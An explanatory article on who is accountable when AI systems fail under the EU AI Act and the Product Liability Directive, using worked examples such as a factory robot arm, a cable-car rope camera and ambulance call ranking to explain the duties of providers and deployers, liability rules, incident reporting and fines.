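# Who is accountable when AI fails under the EU AI Act, and how court rulings may change the answer

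## Roles, rules and kinds of liability

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act sets rules for businesses and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI in the EU, and the rules are stricter where the risk is higher. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine forbidden practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk AI systems, which must meet the Act's full safety requirements. A system is high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product, as with software for robot-assisted surgery, or because it has a listed sensitive use, such as sorting CVs or scoring loan applicants. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry only transparency duties, and most AI carries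 few duties or none.

The Act gives victims no right to compensation. Someone who is injured by an AI system, or loses a job or loan because of one, has to sue under product liability law, tort law (the general law of civil wrongs), consumer law or data protection law. Who is accountable for a failure therefore depends on several bodies of law, which may hold different companies responsible.

### One accident and the parties behind it

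Suppose a software firm supplies a vision model that detects people in camera images. A robot maker builds the model into a robot arm so that the arm stops when somebody comes close, and sells the arm under its own brand. A factory buys the arm for its assembly line. The model fails to detect a worker who is crouching beside the arm, and the arm keeps moving and breaks the worker's shoulder.

The AI Act assigns roles according to what each party does, whatever the parties call themselves. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of the definitions. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. The robot maker would normally be the provider of the system that stops the arm. It is also a product manufacturer,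 because it makes a regulated product that is sold with an AI system under its name. For many kinds of product, the Act treats such a company as the provider even if somebody else wrote the software. The factory is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority, and not for personal, non-professional purposes. If the robot came from outside the EU, the importer and any distributor would have to carry out their own checks. The worker has no duties under this scheme.

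The vision firm is harder to classify. If it only supplies a part for the robot maker's system, it is a third-party supplier, and the Act requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and help it will give the provider. If it sells a finished AI system under its own name, it is the provider of that system. Separate rules apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many systems, but a model that only spots people in a camera image is probably too narrow to count as one.

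A factory that buys a high-risk system can become its provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

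The factory robot has been a special case since July 2026, when an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery into a part of the Act's annex where only a few of the Act's articles apply. The parties in the example still fit the Act's definitions, but its high-risk duties no longer bind the robot maker or the factory directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French body that follows occupational risks, lists "a vision system that detects humans" as an example of the technology affected and warns that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

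The Commission must carry over the provisions on technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but it does not have to carry over the article on deployers. The rules on careful use for a factory that runs such a robot will therefore have to come mainly from workplace safety law. Medical devices, however, stayed where they were in the annex, so the maker of a surgical robot is a provider and the hospital that uses it is a deployer, each with the duties that the Act attaches to the role.

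### Three meanings of accountability

Calling a company accountable for the worker's injury can mean that it must answer to a regulator, compensate the worker, or pay another business in the chain.

Regulators can hold someone accountable for breaching a duty under the AI Act even if nobody is hurt. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, enforce most of the Act, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the penalty rules that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a breach of the main provider or deployer duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For forbidden practices, the limits rise to €35 million or 7%. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures is the limit. An authority that sets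 a fine must consider, among other things, how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, but the injured person receives none of the money.

The worker has to claim compensation in the civil courts. The natural basis for a claim against the robot maker and the vision firm is product liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, contains the new EU rules. Its term "manufacturer" is wider than the AI Act's "product manufacturer". It covers anyone who makes a product, including software, or who presents themselves as its maker by putting a name or trademark on it. The vision firm can therefore be liable as the manufacturer of a component even where the AI Act treats it only as a supplier. The factory is not liable under the Directive because it only uses the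 robot, so a claim against it needs another basis in national law, which the Directive leaves intact. That claim may be weak. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance largely replaces a worker's claim against the employer.

The Directive is also limited to death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used purely for professional purposes, and loss of private data. A person whom a faulty program wrongly rejects for a job has suffered none of these harms and must rely on other law, such as discrimination or data protection rules.

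Contract claims decide who finally bears the cost. The Directive compensates only natural persons, so the factory may claim its lost production from the robot maker under the sales contract. After paying the worker, the robot maker may seek reimbursement from the vision firm under a warranty in the supply contract or a right of recourse in national law. Businesses are fairly free to divide such costs among themselves. For example, a robot maker can agree to give up its recourse against a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. However, no contract can limit a company's liability to the worker under the Directive.

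Several parties can therefore be accountable for one accident. A regulator might fine the robot maker for poor documentation, while the worker collects compensation from the importer, which then recovers the money from the vision firm under a warranty.

### Fault, defect and causation

Liability to a victim comes in two main forms. One is fault-based liability, which requires proof that the defendant acted wrongly or carelessly. The worker might have to show that the factory had ignored the robot's maintenance schedule, or that the vision firm had tested its model only on people who were standing up. Proving fault is often difficult with AI because the developer holds the evidence and it takes an expert to interpret.

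Strict liability needs no proof of fault. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian software businesses, explains that the manufacturer is liable if the product was defective and caused damage, however carefully the manufacturer worked. Under this rule, a firm that sells an AI tool is treated like a manufacturer of physical goods such as kettles.

Strict liability is not automatic liability, though. The worker still has to prove a defect, the damage, and the link between them.

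A product has a defect when it does not provide the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. An injury alone does not prove a defect. If the robot maker advertised the arm as safe to work beside, people may expect it to notice somebody crouching. If the instructions call for a fence around the arm, the expectation is lower, although a court would also consider how people could foreseeably use it. Causation means that the defect led to the harm. If the arm was moving too fast to stop in time even if the model had recognised the worker, the missed detection would be a failing but not the cause of the broken shoulder. In some situations the Directive eases the burden of proof with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as proved unless the defendant shows otherwise.

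Often more than one company is liable for the same damage. Under joint and several liability, each company owes the victim the whole sum, and the companies settle their shares among themselves. If the worker's loss is €200,000 and both the robot maker and the vision firm are liable, the worker can collect all of it from the robot maker. The robot maker may then seek a share, such as €120,000, from the vision firm. If the vision firm has gone bankrupt, the robot maker bears the loss. Under the EU's Directive, a manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes because a third party was careless, such as a factory that switched off a warning light. The injured worker's own carelessness can reduce or cancel the sum.

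### How case law forms in the EU

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, while the Product Liability Directive must first be turned into national law by each state. In both cases, national courts hear disputes between private parties, establish the facts and order payment.

When a case depends on what an EU rule means, the national court can pause it and ask the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to interpret the rule. Lawyers call this a reference for a preliminary ruling. Any national court may refer a question, and a court whose decision nobody can appeal generally must, unless the answer is already clear. In the worker's case, the question might be whether a robot is defective when its maker could have sent out a safety update and did not. The Court of Justice interprets the rule, and the national court then applies that interpretation to the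 facts and decides who wins. The process commonly takes more than a year.

The answer binds the court that asked, and courts in every other member state must read the rule the same way. An interpretation given for one technology therefore also applies to another if both fall under the same definition of a defect. Existing rulings on defective products may not all apply to AI, however, because nearly all of them interpret the 1985 directive, and they carry over to the new one only as far as the rules have stayed the same.

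Fault-based liability is mostly national law, so the Court of Justice has a much smaller role in it. Each country's courts decide whether a factory was careless, following their own precedents. A German judgment on that point does not bind an Austrian judge, nor does an American verdict bind any European court. Foreign rulings can still persuade, and a judge facing the first case of its kind may well look at how a court elsewhere reasoned about similar facts.

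Providers of general-purpose models can challenge their fines more directly in the EU's courts, because the Commission imposes those fines. Judges in Luxembourg may cancel, lower or raise the fine.

### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cooley stresses that it did not change the start dates for the duties on general-purpose models (August 2025) or the AI Office's enforcement powers (August 2026).

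| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight AI practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties; transparency duties for new chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
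| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices; deadline for the matching machinery requirements |

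The rules are more lenient for products already on sale than the table suggests. According to the European Union's amending regulation, a maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A surgical robot launched in early 2028 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

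The product liability rules have their own cut-off date. After a correction in May 2026, the Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the older rules still govern earlier ones. The Directive also depends on national legislation, which countries are passing at different speeds. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its new law on 8 October 2026, and that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. The delay could matter to an Austrian victim, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. An Austrian court would have to interpret the country's 1988 statute as closely in line with the Directive as its wording allows, and a victim whose claim still failed might only have a claim against the state.

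The new liability rules will apply about a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties, or about 20 months before them for AI in regulated products. A breach of mandatory safety requirements is one ground on which a court can presume a defect. Until the high-risk duties apply, claimants who want to rely on such a breach will mostly have to use older safety law, which in the worker's case means the rules for machinery.

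## What the AI Act requires of providers and product manufacturers

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which must make the system safe before sale, tell customers how well it works and act when it fails. Suppose a company builds a camera system into its cable cars. An AI model examines images of the moving steel rope and raises an alarm when it finds broken wires. The company states in the instructions that the model misses 1% of dangerous damage. The model then misses a damaged stretch, the rope fails and a passenger is seriously injured. If the company sold the cable car after August 2028, when the high-risk rules for regulated products take effect, the authorities would check whether it had met each of the provider's duties.

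### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system connected with a regulated product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A safety component has a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. The rope camera meets both conditions for being high-risk.

The July 2026 amendments slightly narrowed the definition of a safety component. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, AI that serves only quality control, convenience or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The cable car company's rope camera would therefore still be a safety component even if the company called it a quality-control tool, because its failure would endanger passengers. A camera that only checks the cabins for scratched paint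 would stay outside the high-risk rules.

A different exception covers systems with a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment. They are not high-risk if they pose no significant risk of harm and do only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The provider decides this itself, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules can face a fine.

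The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on these questions. It missed the deadline and released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still follow them.

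Under the draft, how a company presents and sells its system matters more than the label it chooses. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that a general ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material or programming examples make such uses feasible and foreseeable. The provider has to exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" in everything it publishes. A company that advertises how well its chatbot ranks job applicants could not rely on a clause in its terms that forbids use in recruitment. The draft also treats an AI agent as a single system, so a provider cannot claim the exception for limited tasks by dividing the agent into harmless steps.

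### When the product manufacturer counts as the provider

Even if the cable car company bought the model from a software firm, it is the provider under Article 25(3) when the system reaches the market together with the cable car under the company's name or trademark. The same applies if the company sells the cable car first and later puts the camera system into service under its own name. If the software firm instead sells a complete rope inspection system to cable car operators under its own brand, that firm is the provider.

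This rule lets the regulator hold one company responsible for the whole product. The manufacturer cannot use the excuse that it never saw the training data, because it has to obtain what it needs from its supplier through the written agreement that the Act requires. Since the July 2026 amendments, breaching the rules on that agreement can itself lead to a fine.

Article 25(3) covers only safety components of products listed in the part of the annex where the Act applies in full. That part includes cable cars, lifts and medical devices, but no longer includes machinery.

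### Duties before sale

Article 9 requires the provider to maintain a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, and evaluate those that could arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add protective measures against those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", which the Act does not define numerically. Ice on a mountain cable car is foreseeable, so the company would need to show that it had considered how ice affects the images.

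The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and probability thresholds that it has set in advance. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and conditions in which customers will use the system. If the company had photographed all its sample ropes in a dry test hall, it would probably have breached this article, even with a very large number of images. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect safety or, for example in recruitment software, lead to discrimination.

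The company then needs records that let others check its work. Under Article 11, it must prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it for ten years. Under Article 12, the system must record events automatically. These logs could show whether the camera photographed the damaged stretch and how the model rated it. The company must keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a rope, since a flaw the model misses in January might not cause an accident until autumn.

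Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that affect that accuracy. They must also cover maintenance, software updates and human oversight. If the company knew that ice made detection worse and did not mention it, its instructions were incomplete even if the 1% figure was correct.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The staff in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and "unexpected performance", override the output and stop the system safely. The provider must also take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. This oversight works better against false alarms than against missed damage. If the control room screen shows only alarms, staff have nothing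 to check when the model misses a flaw. The company might therefore have to display image quality or ask for a manual inspection when ice covers the rope. The operator must also assign competent people to oversee the system.

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity consistently throughout their life. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The Act does not define accuracy, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) points out. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through a backup, and must withstand attempts to manipulate them.

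Technical standards should eventually make these requirements more precise. A provider that follows an officially published EU standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements. But the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a research note for the European Parliament. Providers still have no official standard for deciding whether a 1% miss rate is good enough.

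Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, later changes to the system, monitoring and incident reports. The system must also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A small company may do this on a smaller scale, but it must still achieve the required level of protection. After an accident, these procedures help to show whether one engineer made a mistake or the company never planned to test for a condition such as ice.

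Article 16 lists the provider's duties, including the formal steps before sale. The system must pass a conformity assessment. For the cable car, an outside body is involved under the usual product-law procedure, while for most listed uses, such as recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. In both cases, the provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Drawing up the declaration makes the provider responsible for compliance, so the company could not pass that responsibility to the outside body.

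### Duties after sale

Once a provider has reason to think that its system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If it learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Under EU market surveillance law, the risk must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use.

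The provider cannot avoid these duties by ignoring how its product performs, because Article 72 requires it to collect and review information on the product in use. If three cable car operators had reported before the accident that the product missed damage in frost, the company should have noticed the pattern and warned the others. The provider must follow a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

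Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms listed in the Act's definition. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

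| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The company would have up to 15 days to report the passenger's injury, or 10 if the passenger had died. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. If an engineer retrained the model on images of icy ropes the day after the accident and did not keep the old version, this might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

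Under Article 73, providers of AI medical devices must report only breaches of fundamental rights law, because medical device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

It is less clear when Article 73 starts to bind providers. The *Article 73* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the article is not in the sections that the Digital Omnibus postponed. But it probably binds no provider yet, because the rules that define high-risk systems start only in December 2027, and most systems sold before then are exempt.

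The Commission's guidance on incidents is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the European Commission did not publish a draft and a reporting template until 26 September 2025. Comments closed on 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. Companies need a final version because the definition of a serious incident leaves much open. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

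### How the Act treats unexpected output

The Act has no general rule on unexpected AI output. Its definition of an AI system covers machines that infer from their input how to produce an output, so it allows for results that developers did not specify. Article 9 refers to probability thresholds, and Article 15 requires providers to declare an accuracy level, which would make little sense if every error were a breach. Whether the provider has failed in its duties depends on the use, the declared accuracy and what the provider should have known.

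Suppose the company tested its model on 10,000 images of dangerous rope damage and the model missed 100 of them, which gives the declared rate of 1%. If the misses were spread evenly over all kinds of rope and weather, the accident was one of the failures the company had predicted. The company may then have complied with the Act, but only if 1% was an appropriate level and the remaining risk was acceptable. That might be so if technicians also inspected the rope every week. If the camera was the only safeguard for a cabin high above a valley, a rate of 1% could be far too high even if the company declared it honestly.

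The result changes if the errors are concentrated in one situation. Suppose 400 of the test images showed icy ropes and 80 of the 100 misses were among them. The model then misses 20% of dangerous damage on icy ropes and about 0.2% on all the others. The overall rate is still 1%, as declared. But the company knew from its own tests, or could easily have worked out, that the system performs badly in weather that every mountain cable car encounters. It probably breached the duties on risk management and instructions, and perhaps the duty on data, even though it met its declared average.

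Similar problems arise when a system judges people. Developers can often train many models that have about the same overall accuracy but disagree on individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. One model might reject a job applicant whom another would have invited to an interview. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act therefore requires providers to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They recommend that providers train several comparable models, measure how often these disagree about a person, and give deployers that information. The Act's wording partly supports this, since the instructions must describe performance "regarding specific persons or groups of persons". However, this duty applies only "when appropriate", and a court could decide that it covers categories of people, such as older applicants, without requiring a figure for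 each individual.

A provider may still be responsible when its system is used outside the intended purpose. Suppose an operator fits a replacement rope with a different coating, and the model misclassifies broken wires as part of the coating's pattern. Operators replace ropes regularly, so the provider should probably have foreseen this and either tested other ropes or warned against them. If the operator had moved the camera to a harbour crane, the provider would have a much better defence. Frohnapfel and colleagues likewise conclude that a provider's responsibility extends to reasonably foreseeable applications but not to arbitrary uses by deployers.

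A system's output can also change over time. If an update causes the model to overlook damage that it used to detect, the provider may have breached the duty of consistent performance. If a system continues to learn after sale, planned changes that the provider described in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification. An unplanned change can count as one, and the system then needs a new assessment. An unchanged model can also lose accuracy if conditions change, for instance because rope makers switch to a new alloy. This is not a modification of the system, but the provider's monitoring should detect the loss of accuracy.

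The Act does not define "malfunctioning", so it is uncertain whether such a change counts as one. On a narrow reading, a system malfunctions only if it performs worse than the provider declared. On a wider reading, the rope camera malfunctions whenever it fails to find dangerous damage. The wider reading seems more plausible for incident reports. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers an "incident" as well as a malfunctioning, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning for the authorities among the purposes in the Commission's draft guidance. If providers waited for proof of substandard performance, their reports would often come too late to warn anyone. The company should therefore report the passenger's injury even if it believes the miss was within the declared 1%.

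If a high-risk system meets every requirement but still presents a risk, Article 82 requires the authorities to make the provider or another responsible company remove that risk. They could, for example, order the company to switch the cable cars to manual rope inspection in freezing weather. The company would then have to bear the cost even though it had broken no rule.

### Where product law already gives equal protection

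Manufacturers of regulated products complained for years that the AI Act would make them do the same work twice. The Act already let them combine its documentation, testing and reports with those that product law requires. The Digital Omnibus went further by adding Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties for AI in regulated products.

The Commission can use this power only where product law contains requirements that protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the Act does. The change must not lower the Act's overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which systems benefit, which duties it is limiting and how far. For example, if the rules for cable cars already demanded an equally strict risk analysis of AI components, the Commission could relax Article 9 for the rope camera.

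The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include risk management, data, accuracy, quality management and corrective action. It does not cover monitoring after sale or incident reports. The safety requirement should therefore survive, but it may move from the AI Act to another law. A regulator or an injured passenger looking for a breach will have to check both laws, and two products with similar AI components may fall under different rules.

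### Duties of general-purpose model providers

Providers of general-purpose AI models have a separate, shorter set of duties. Article 53 requires them to document how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give companies that build AI systems on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

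Article 53 does not require a general-purpose model to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, because the model has no single intended purpose to measure accuracy against. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on a large language model, and the tool ranks applicants by irrelevant details in their CVs. The company is the provider of the high-risk system and must make it accurate enough for recruitment. The model provider has failed in its own duties if it gave the company inadequate information about the model's known weaknesses.

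Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A model falls into this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Unlike Article 73, Article 55 sets no number of days. The Commission has issued a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

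Providers can use the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. It does not give them the legal presumption that comes with an official standard, and Marcelin reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. For accountability within the company, the Code requires providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for this part of the Code because it most needs clarification. If a dangerous model reaches the public, the resulting documents should show who had the task of preventing it.

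A company that sells an AI system built on its own model is the provider of both. If the system is high-risk, the provider usually reports serious incidents to the AI Office rather than a national authority, except for AI in regulated products.

### Fines

A provider that breaches its duties under Article 16, which cover nearly everything from risk management to corrective action, can be fined up to the general limit of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For giving an authority false, incomplete or misleading information, the limit is €7.5 million or 1%. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €20 million for misleading answers about the rope tests. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures. Since July 2026, the same has applied to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, except when the fine is for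 a forbidden practice.

Good conduct after a failure can also lower a company's fine under Article 99. The authority must consider, where appropriate, whether the company reported the breach itself, how well it cooperated and what it did to reduce the harm.

Articles 72 and 73 are not on the list of breaches that can be fined up to a maximum of €15 million. A company with no procedure for reporting incidents breaches Article 17, which is subject to that maximum. If a company has a procedure but sends one report late, the penalty seems to depend mainly on national law, so it could differ between countries. However, the AI Office can apply the same maximum to any breach of the Act involving the systems it supervises.

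Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same general limits, but only if it finds that they acted intentionally or negligently. For fines under Article 99, intention and negligence are only factors to consider.

### What an affected person can obtain

The injured passenger can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, as can anyone else with grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the passenger to an investigation, a particular decision or compensation.

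Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system with a listed use. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could ask the employer what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The request goes to the deployer, not the provider that built the software, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it. The cable car passenger does not have this right, because a rope camera is high-risk as part of a product, not because of a listed use.

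The AI Act is on the EU's list of laws whose breach allows approved consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many people. They can ask a court to stop a practice that breaks the Act, but compensation still requires a basis in other law.

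## What the AI Act leaves to deployers, and when a deployer becomes the provider

A provider can test a system and explain its limits, but somebody else usually runs it, so the AI Act gives deployers a shorter list of duties about how they use it. For example, a public ambulance service might buy software that uses an AI model to give each emergency call a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which a call handler can change before an ambulance leaves. The system is high-risk because the Act lists ranking emergency calls as a sensitive use. The software company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer.

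### The deployer's own duties

Article 26 requires the ambulance service to take technical and organisational measures so that its staff follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions limit the model to calls in German and French, the service cannot use it to rank calls in Turkish. The service must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A call handler who needs a supervisor's permission to raise a call's priority would probably lack that authority.

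Deployers must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that they control it. The ambulance service can't choose who calls, but it does choose its telephone equipment, so it would be responsible if a new system distorted callers' voices.

The service must monitor the software and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that the software may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, Article 73's reporting rules apply to the service itself. Suspending use is also dangerous if nobody in the control room can still rank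 calls without the software.

The other duties concern records and information. The service must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when a system with a listed use makes or supports decisions about them, which is awkward to do during a call for an ambulance. Public authorities must register their use of such systems and may not use one that is missing from the EU database.

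### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before first use, how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, if they use a system with a listed use other than operating critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The ambulance service and a private contractor that runs ambulances for the region must both carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain that ranks job applicants does not have to.

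The assessment must describe how and how often the service will use the software, which groups it is likely to affect, what could harm them and how staff will oversee the software. It must also set out what the service will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. The ambulance service might find that the software is more likely to wrongly rank calls from people with speech impairments, and decide that a person should always rank those calls.

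The service must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. Since July 2026, it can reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law requires. Article 27 does not require a deployer to abandon a system whose risks look serious. Breaching the article is not among the violations that carry the Act's €15 million maximum, so penalties will depend mainly on national law.

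### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on all the provider's duties for a high-risk system in three situations.

A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. An ambulance service would do this if it replaced a software company's logo with its own and offered the software to neighbouring regions. It would remain a deployer if it only showed its crest on the control room's login page and the software kept the maker's name. The Act allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently after a change of name, but does not specify how far such a contract would bind a regulator.

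A deployer may also become the provider by making a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Schnurr (2026) gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE that received support or input from CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. A retailer buys software that ranks outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the software to pick employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If these changes were not foreseen in the original assessment, the retailer has probably become the provider of the modified system, which then needs a new conformity assessment. EU guidance on product rules lets a company reuse earlier tests for anything the change does not affect.

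If the retailer only adjusted the scoring weights in the vendor's settings menu, within a range the vendor had assessed, it would have a good argument that it was still a deployer. But Schnurr treats even this case as uncertain, because new weights can change the risks without any change to the code. Routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications raises the same problem if it makes the software less accurate for some groups.

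Deployers have more freedom to adapt a system if the provider's original assessment covered many settings and kinds of data. If it covered only one narrow configuration, they are more likely to become providers without noticing. A series of minor updates can also amount to a substantial modification, so Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking for this periodically.

Finally, a company becomes the provider if it gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company connects a recruiting tool to a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and receives a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not altered the underlying model. Using the same chat system to write interview invitations does not make it high-risk. It is unclear whether a company becomes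 a provider when its HR staff ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' qualifications and then rank the candidates themselves. A strict reading would make many ordinary users providers.

The chat system's sales material can affect whether an employer that uses it to rank applicants becomes the provider. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a maker that presents its system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses is the provider of a high-risk system from the start, so the employer would only be a deployer. If the maker had clearly excluded recruitment, the employer would probably become the provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

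### What the first provider still owes

When another company becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. The vendor of the retailer's hiring software would no longer be accountable under the AI Act for the modified version, but would remain the provider of the copies it sold to others. Product liability law has its own rule on modified products.

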